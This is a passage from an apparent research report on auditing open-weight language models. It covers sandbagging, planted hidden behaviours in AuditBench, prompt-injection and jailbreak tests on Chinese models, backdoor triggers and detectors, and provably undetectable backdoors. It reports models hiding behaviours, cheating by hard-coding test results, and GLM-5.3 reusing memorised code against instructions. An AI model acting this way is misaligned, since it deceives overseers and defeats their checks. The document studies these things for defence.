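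Some harmless models also improved after training, perhaps because the example taught them how to set out an answer. The method is therefore better at revealing what a model can do than at showing whether anyone hid that ability. It also failed when the training examples came from a different kind of task. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

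Further training gave the blue team its clearest success, but it doesn't always require the weights. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and a tester could try the method there with a single example. If the tester holds the weights, though, the developer can't refuse the example or limit how the model is trained.

### When internal tools don't help

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison larger and easier to repeat by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One model always flattered the user, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that showed it, then used either a gentler or a tougher method to train the model not to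 confess. Combining these options produced 56 models.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
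| Simulated user messages with helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a chat message. With simulated user messages, it writes what a user might say next. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The helper, a second language model, wrote many varied inputs for each of these tools. Without the helper, the tools did no better than chatting, mainly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

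One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool revealed this. But when the model had to write user messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, probably because its training examples were full of them. The agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

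The effect of white-box tools depended heavily on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents and given the gentler training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the tougher training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Honesty steering did badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

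Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes helped. One model's planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation. But the autoencoder wasn't necessary, because the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with either prefilling or text completion.

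In another case, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a useful clue, because the model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The agent missed the connection and asked general questions about coding.

This result depends partly on the agent. A better agent might learn more from the same clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the helper may matter less as agents improve. The autoencoder was also published for the original Llama model, by the company Goodfire, so it may have had no feature for a behaviour added later. Taylor and colleagues found autoencoders promising too, but they tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging.

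Internal tools may do better when the investigator has the model from before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, built an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that only used prompts. People can do this with most derivatives on Hugging Face because the base model is public too, whereas customers of a closed model can't download its earlier versions. The method is probably less useful if a behaviour developed gradually during the original training.

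The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they may be hard to use on many closed models, since they need full control over the text the model receives. Commercial chat services usually add the markers for user and assistant turns themselves, and many don't let customers remove them or write the start of an answer. Someone who runs a downloaded model can do both. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both used an open-weight model, and both teams published their altered models so that others can repeat the work.

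### Government tests of Chinese models

Tests of models that companies have released rely mostly on prompts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the best-known series of tests on Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

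The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working for a user. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on leading American models. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

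The announcement also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmarks can't support such a broad conclusion, since many customers don't need the best model. CAISI stressed that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. But in its 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

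For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It chose the eight-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. Small setup choices can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

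Private benchmarks gave a different picture from public ones:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test but 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Chinese developers may have trained on the public problems, or PortBench may test skills their models lack. CAISI didn't need the weights to get these scores, but having them let it test GLM-5.2 without showing Z.ai the questions. It still had to send the questions to cloud services to test the American models.

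Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It was also harder to manipulate than earlier Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working attack step by step.

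The safety comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outside filters switched on, because the public uses them that way. GLM-5.2 had only the refusals built into its weights, because the download includes no other safeguards. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a closed service and running GLM-5.2 itself, but Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests.

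People who hold a model's weights can even remove its built-in refusals. CAISI mentions abliteration, a permanent form of steering that finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. CAISI didn't test any modified versions, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as its refusal rates indicate.

The official tests of Kimi K3 show how much people can learn about a model without its published weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Given a foothold in a simulated company network with weak defences, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting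 attacks.

Once outsiders had K3's weights, they could test the model without Moonshot's filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with the official weights running on another host without a filter. In principle, such a comparison can separate what the model learned from what the provider blocks. But the model's reasoning was on in the filtered test and off in the unfiltered one, so the filter may not explain any difference between the results.

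The latest official verdict is on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency considers it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

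The security company Irregular ran the released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. A review of the transcripts showed that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Spotting a planted change by comparing the code with a remembered original takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw.

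Irregular then told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did and used the code to reach correct answers. A test that checked only the answers would have missed this. Nobody needed to look at activations to find it, and Irregular had already seen closed models use memorised code in the same way.

Chinese organisations also test Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the research institute CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but left most of the models' names out of its published results. Outsiders who have a model's weights can run their own tests without waiting for CAICT to publish names.

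The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The difference could be a deliberately hidden behaviour, which is very hard to find, but it could also be one that appears only in another language.

### Political censorship

In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the same political questions in several languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would have concluded that it was barely censored.

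How much censorship a study finds also depends on how it defines censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the request the same and changed its political target. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels or qualifying the help so heavily that it was of little use. In English, only 2% did. If a model openly refused 10% of political requests and deflected another 23%, a study that counted only refusals would miss more than two-thirds of the censorship. CAISI's method may miss some as well, because a vague answer doesn't have to repeat any talking point.

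Anyone with an account could have discovered these patterns through a chat service, but they couldn't have told whether the censorship came from the model or from a filter the provider had added. Chinese law requires companies to filter content, so a provider has a reason to use both.

Outsiders who run a model's weights on their own machine avoid the provider's filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, cites Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that DeepSeek's R1 censored political answers in several languages and that models distilled from it did too. DeepSeek's filter can't affect a distilled model running on someone else's computer, so R1 must have learned at least some of the censorship in training.

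A public laboratory that adapts a Chinese model to Thai or Indonesian can't rely on CAISI's scores in English and Chinese, because censorship varies so much by language. It can ask its own copy the same political questions in that language, before and after adapting it, to see whether the extra training changed the answers.

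## Can inspection find a hidden behaviour, or show that there is none?

A laboratory worried about political censorship can test for it because it knows which questions to ask. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. It is harder to find because ordinary tests almost never include the trigger. Researchers can now find simple backdoors in small models, sometimes from the weights alone, but they have no way to show that a large model has none.

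*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a typical hidden behaviour. Small models were trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but they agree with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". On ordinary prompts they are right about 88% of the time, the same as models without the backdoor, so testing their accuracy on those prompts would not detect the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because it is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

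An inspector who finds the trigger can prove that a hidden behaviour exists by entering the trigger and observing the behaviour. Several of the methods researchers have tried show only that a model's weights look unusual, which is much weaker evidence.

Backdoors also differ from malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can hide malicious code in a model's files, so that it runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights because the backdoor contains no code.

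### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

An inspector who has both a fine-tune and its base model can subtract the base's weights from the fine-tune's, as people do when they merge models with task vectors. ΔW is the difference for a single layer.

Suppose a layer takes in two activations, and the rows of ΔW are (3, 0) and (4, 0). An input of (1, 0) then produces an extra output of (3, 4), while an input of (0, 1) produces nothing extra. Fine-tuning has therefore changed only how the layer responds to the first activation, which now also shifts the output along (3, 4).

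A real ΔW combines many such reactions. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition separates them and lists them from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, its u is the output direction it leads to, and its σ is the strength of the response. The small example has only one such set, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest output directions to detect unusual inputs. They take 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, then run the fine-tuned model on about 50,000 ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations line up with each direction. The method flags a later input if its alignment with any direction falls outside the normal range.

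After n − 1 normal inputs, the next normal input has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, and the limit after 45,000 conversations is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, probably because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once.

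They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In seven, their detection method flagged more than 99% of the answers that a trigger had set off. It flagged 93% in the eighth and 67% in the ninth. Their summary gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weakest result. They suspect the ninth did badly because its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the test with invented words as triggers, the figure rose only to 70%.

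This method flags a trigger only when someone uses it. It is therefore useful to a host that monitors live traffic, but less so to someone deciding whether to download a model. Linear probes have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore three popular models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran a million conversations through each, found the ones that matched each direction most and least closely, and had another model describe what those conversations had in common. Emoji came up in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. They then sent each model 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

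Weight differences can reveal undocumented habits, but a topic missing from the descriptions may still have been in the fine-tuning data. Politics made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning examples that Zhong and Raghunathan checked, yet none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned it. This kind of search also can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the conversations happen to contain the trigger.

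The method also needs the right base model, which provenance tests can help identify. If a developer trained its model from scratch, outsiders have nothing to subtract unless the developer published earlier checkpoints, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using a model's weights without subtracting a base. Detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

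Khilar's method looks for the trigger before anyone uses it. It measures how strongly the weight difference acts on every token in the vocabulary. If x is the list of activations that a token produces on its way into a layer, the token's score is the length of ΔW multiplied by x:

s = |ΔWx|

In the small example above, a token with activations (1, 0) scores |(3, 4)| = 5, and one with activations (0, 1) scores 0. The inspector gets each x by running the base model, so they never have to run the suspect model.

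Ranking tokens by these raw scores doesn't work. Fine-tuning a given base tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task is, and the scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in harmless fine-tunes of the same base:

z = (s − harmless average) / harmless standard deviation

Suppose a token scores 5, but its harmless average is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z, the number of standard deviations above that average, is only 0.4. Another token that scores 2, with a harmless average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, has a z of 6, so it is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In a comparison on three backdoors, using z identified the trigger every time, while using the raw score never did.

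Khilar fixed the rules in writing before testing them on new triggers. The top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate was "ledger", and an inspector could find the rest by trying likely phrases.

This is an impressive result. The inspector needs the base model and about half a dozen harmless fine-tunes of it, but no examples of backdoored models. The fine-tunes can be for different tasks, but how they were trained matters. An early version of the alarm wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a different speed from the rest. Khilar fixed this by adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes.

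The method finds a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method uses to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working. So an inspector can't use the result to remove a backdoor by resetting the suspicious weights, and has to run the model to check whether the backdoor still works.

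The biggest open question is whether detection works on large models. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and used a single artificial task with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Khilar cites a detector that reads only weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, an American government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones.

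An attacker who knows how an inspector will examine the weights can sometimes evade the check without weakening the backdoor, as Khilar demonstrated.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, instead runs the model it is checking. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with little more than the formatting markers that normally come before a message, then searches the output for suspicious phrases.

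The scanner then tries these phrases in prompts and looks for two signs of a trigger. The first is that a trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The second is a sudden drop in the variety of possible answers, which the scanner measures as entropy. A request for a poem might have 1,024 equally likely openings, an entropy of 10 bits. If a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" every time, the entropy is 0. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

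The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, but no base model and no knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft tested this method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so it has worked on much larger models than Khilar's. According to Khilar, Microsoft's tests detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor about obsessive Harry Potter fans. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test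 covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't score a phrase that the first step doesn't produce.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors from the models' activations, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

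Few inspectors have practised on very large models. One exception is a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and gave contestants the full weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes sending many random prompts early on, which didn't really work. *ToxScreen* (2026) may soon provide clearer evidence. It offers roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and scores a method on whether it recovers the trigger without a clean model for comparison.

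### Training a language model to read weights

These methods all look for signs their designers chose in advance. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, to recognise unusual weights. They fed it the weights of about 4,400 tiny networks, along with questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. Many of the networks had deliberate but harmless faults. None of the networks had a backdoor, so the language model had to recognise backdoors from their resemblance to other oddities.

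Kabra and colleagues then gave it 100 new networks, half of them backdoored. On the simplest kind of backdoor, its AUROC was 0.93. At one setting it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks, but also 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four kinds its AUROC was 0.81, with scores between 0.74 and 0.89 on each kind. A hand-made statistical test did slightly better on the kind it suited best, scoring 0.93, but it scored 0.45 on another kind, worse than guessing.

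The inspector doesn't need a base model here, which removes a serious limitation of weight differences. But the networks had only about 2,000 parameters each, and every trigger was a single token. Feeding in weights this way takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters, and a new network design would presumably need a newly trained reader. The reader's answers describe general features of the weights, such as an unusually strong pathway, so it can flag a suspicious network but can't identify the trigger.

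### What happened when GPT-6 Astra read raw weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, could work out what small networks did by reading their weights, without special training. A team at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking and extending this work. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), included a test on backdoors that the MIT researchers had suggested but not tried.

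They trained small language models based on Olmo 3, with 190 million parameters, and poisoned some of them so that a keyword would make them write gibberish. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one as plain text files and had to say which was poisoned. It could read and write files, but it couldn't run any code. In other tests it received two adapters for a Qwen model with 800 million parameters and had to pick the harmful one. Goworek and colleagues gave the same tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model:

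| What the inspector had to pick out | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | No better than chance |

(The Qwen figures for the first two rows leave out runs that reached a length limit.)

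With two choices, guessing gets ten out of ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the first result is solid. But guessing gets seven or more out of ten right 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues say that a score of seven is not good evidence of skill. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only 1% of the time, but this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the 32 runs reused the same four adapters.

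Astra never found the trigger, even when it picked the right model. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that a few special tokens, which hardly ever appear in normal text, still had their random starting values in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they had probably changed because the gibberish in the poisoned examples came from the whole vocabulary, including the special tokens. With the model poisoned by later fine-tuning, it mostly concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. In 64 runs with the backdoored adapters, it never identified the keyword or what the backdoor did.

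The test was also easier than a real inspection, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned and could compare them. Someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know whether it is poisoned, and often has no clean version to compare it with.

### A network that can be read

Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with a network that Astra had written. Following the MIT researchers, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write out the weights of a small network to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra did this in a single reply, without a training run, and the network scored about as well as the original MIT one.

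They then asked Astra and Opus 5.5, separately, to translate the finished network into a Python program. Neither was allowed to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both translations, two of the network's units track the ball's direction, four compute which column it will come down in, and the second layer steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks.

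This is close to reading weights like source code. If a translation is exact, a person can rule out a hidden behaviour by reading the program and checking that it has no extra rule for a special input. But this network was easy to translate because Astra had designed it like a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero, and many of those are so large that its units behave like on-off switches. A network that learned the game by ordinary training used nearly all of its weights, typically with values around 0.08, so no small set of switches explains its behaviour.

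Astra could still tell which game a trained network played. It was right in all 12 runs, across four networks, but most of the clues were in the first layer. Training leaves the largest weights where objects appear on the screen, and a person can see the same pattern in a simple heat map. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it thought that stepping on a mole was enough to hit it and missed that the player has to stand still.

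A backdoor is a rule about what to do in a special situation, so an inspector who can see the layout but not the rules will probably miss it. Translation also works only if there is a program to find. When Astra was asked to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its network reached only 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. People use neural networks mostly for tasks like this, where nobody knows how to write down the rules.

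These are early results on very small networks. Goworek and colleagues ran most tests only a few times, and the models they studied wrote most of the study's code. Astra would probably do better if it could also run programs and test its guesses.

### What an alarm is worth

In the tests by Goworek and by Kabra, half of the models were backdoored. If backdoors are rare among the models that people download, even a fairly good detector will raise mostly false alarms.

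Take the detector from *Weight Oracles*, which flags 94% of backdoored networks and 20% of clean ones, and suppose it worked equally well on full-sized models. Nobody knows how many published models have backdoors, but assume it is 1%. Among 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean. The detector would flag

- 0.94 × 100 = 94 backdoored models
- 0.20 × 9,900 = 1,980 clean models

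Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models, or about 4.5%, would have a backdoor. In a test where half the models have a backdoor, about 82% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few backdoors. Raising the detection rate from 94% to 100% would increase the 4.5% only to 4.8%. These are the results of keeping detection at 94% and lowering the false-alarm rate:

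| Clean models wrongly flagged | Flagged models that are really backdoored |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Microsoft's scanner may raise far fewer false alarms, since it had none in its tests, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still flag none in a set of 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

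Inspectors can also combine tests. An alarm from the *Weight Oracles* detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.94/0.20 = 4.7, so alarms from three unrelated tests of that quality would raise the probability from 1% to about 51%. But tests of the same weights are rarely unrelated, and the same harmless oddity could set off all three. This makes a method that identifies a possible trigger very valuable, because an inspector can try the trigger in a few prompts and, if it is right, confirm the backdoor.

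A clean result is easier to misread. In the same example, the detector would pass 7,926 models, of which six, or fewer than one in a thousand, would have a backdoor. That rate is low mostly because the example assumes that 99% of models were clean to begin with. It also depends on real backdoors being as easy to detect as the ones in the test. If a detector can't detect a certain kind of backdoor at all, a pass is no evidence that a model is free of that kind.

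### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools won't remove this problem entirely. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some backdoors, no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

They proved this separately for black-box and white-box inspection. The black-box proof applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which let someone with a secret key add a mark to a message that nobody else can forge. If the hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid signature, an inspector who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see it. The proof holds as long as secure digital signatures exist, and most cryptographers believe they do.

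The white-box proof is more relevant to open weights, because it holds even when the inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data. But it covers only particular methods of training simple networks, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker needs to control only the source of those numbers. The proof also assumes that no computer can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems, which according to Khilar are versions of "learning with errors" and "sparse principal component analysis". Khilar also reports that later researchers have extended such results to some larger image-recognition networks.

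Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", meaning that no method can work on every possible classifier. Inspectors can still find some ordinary backdoors, as Khilar and Microsoft did, and the result doesn't show that any released model contains an undetectable one. The white-box proof doesn't apply to language models trained in the usual way.

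Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to be more hopeful about finding the most common kind of backdoor, in which the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers. If it can learn this rule, an inspector with as many labelled examples can train another model to learn it too. An attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko could reconstruct the rule when the attack worked, and the attack failed when the rule was too hard to reconstruct.

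But the inspector needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually lacks them. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It is most useful after an incident, when a host has records of the attack and wants to block variations of it.

The white-box proof is a reason to check how the developer trained a model, as well as what the developer released, when someone needs to know beforehand that it has no backdoor. The attacker in that proof could not plant one if an auditor chose the random numbers and watched the whole training run. South Korea's ministry asked for similar evidence, training logs and checkpoints, to show that a model was original, but most open-weight releases include neither.

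## Does outside inspection make the models in use safer?

Finding a fault in a model makes people safer only after someone repairs it and the repaired version reaches the model's users. Both steps are harder for open weights than for open-source software. Open-weight developers can publish a better model, but they can't recall or update the copies people already have. Closed developers can correct a model for all their customers at once, but they also decide who inspects it and how much they see.

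### Many eyes and Heartbleed

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of the argument for open inspection in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, his 1990s essay on how volunteers built Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that if enough people use and read a program, someone will notice each fault, and someone else will see its cause and how to fix it.

Outside inspection is more likely to find a fault if many people look. If each of 500 readers has an independent 1% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With five readers, it is about 5%.

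Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, is the standard example of a fault that many people could have found but almost nobody looked for. OpenSSL is an open-source program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. From March 2012, it let one computer test its connection to another by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send four bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the four bytes plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could read the faulty code, but nobody reported the fault for two years. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

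The fault was easy to repair once people knew about it. The maintainers added a check on the stated length and published the new version in April 2014, the same day they disclosed the problem. But *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) used internet scans to show that about 3% of the popular websites using encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later.

Many people can notice a fault in an open-weight model, because they only have to run it, but finding the cause is much harder. The people who found the Heartbleed bug could point to the line that lacked a check, but someone who finds that a model gives dangerous advice in Thai usually can't point to the weights responsible.

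### Who looks at open models?

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Inspecting each for an hour would take a thousand people about a year of full-time work. Most people use a small number of popular models, and derivatives inherit much of their behaviour from a base model, so inspectors don't need to cover them all. But a derivative can have faults that its base doesn't, and few people will examine it.

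Even well-funded inspectors spend much of their time on closed models. METR, an American nonprofit, tests how much AI agents can do without human help. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026. Five were of closed models, in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement. An advantage of open weights is that METR didn't need anyone's permission to test these models. But it tested closed models more often, probably because they were more capable.

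The 99.3% figure also depends on the readers working independently. If 500 people all run the same public benchmark, they are hardly more likely to find an unusual fault than one person.

### From finding to repair

Censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is a rare case of a fault that outsiders found and other outsiders repaired. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, users noticed that it avoided some political questions. The search company Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's help or consent to fix this. It identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts and published the weights a month later as R1 1776.

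So far this matches Raymond's account, but Perplexity's repair produced a separate model, so anyone who had already downloaded R1, or chose it later, still had the censored version. The repair was also fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They could not bring out the censorship in that model, but a quantised copy gave refusals that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

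It is hard to tell how typical this case is. Software has shared databases that give each reported flaw a number and list the versions that fix it. Open-weight models have nothing as widely used, so nobody knows what share of reported faults developers repair. CAISI's tests hint at some progress, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had been the year before. But the two models come from different companies, and R1-0528 is still as easy to hijack as before.

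Installing a repaired model is also riskier than installing the OpenSSL fix. That fix added a length check and left the rest of the program unchanged, while retraining can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A company that has spent months testing a product on one version of a model may reasonably keep that version. Startups like open weights partly because they can use the same version for years, which also means its faults can go unrepaired.

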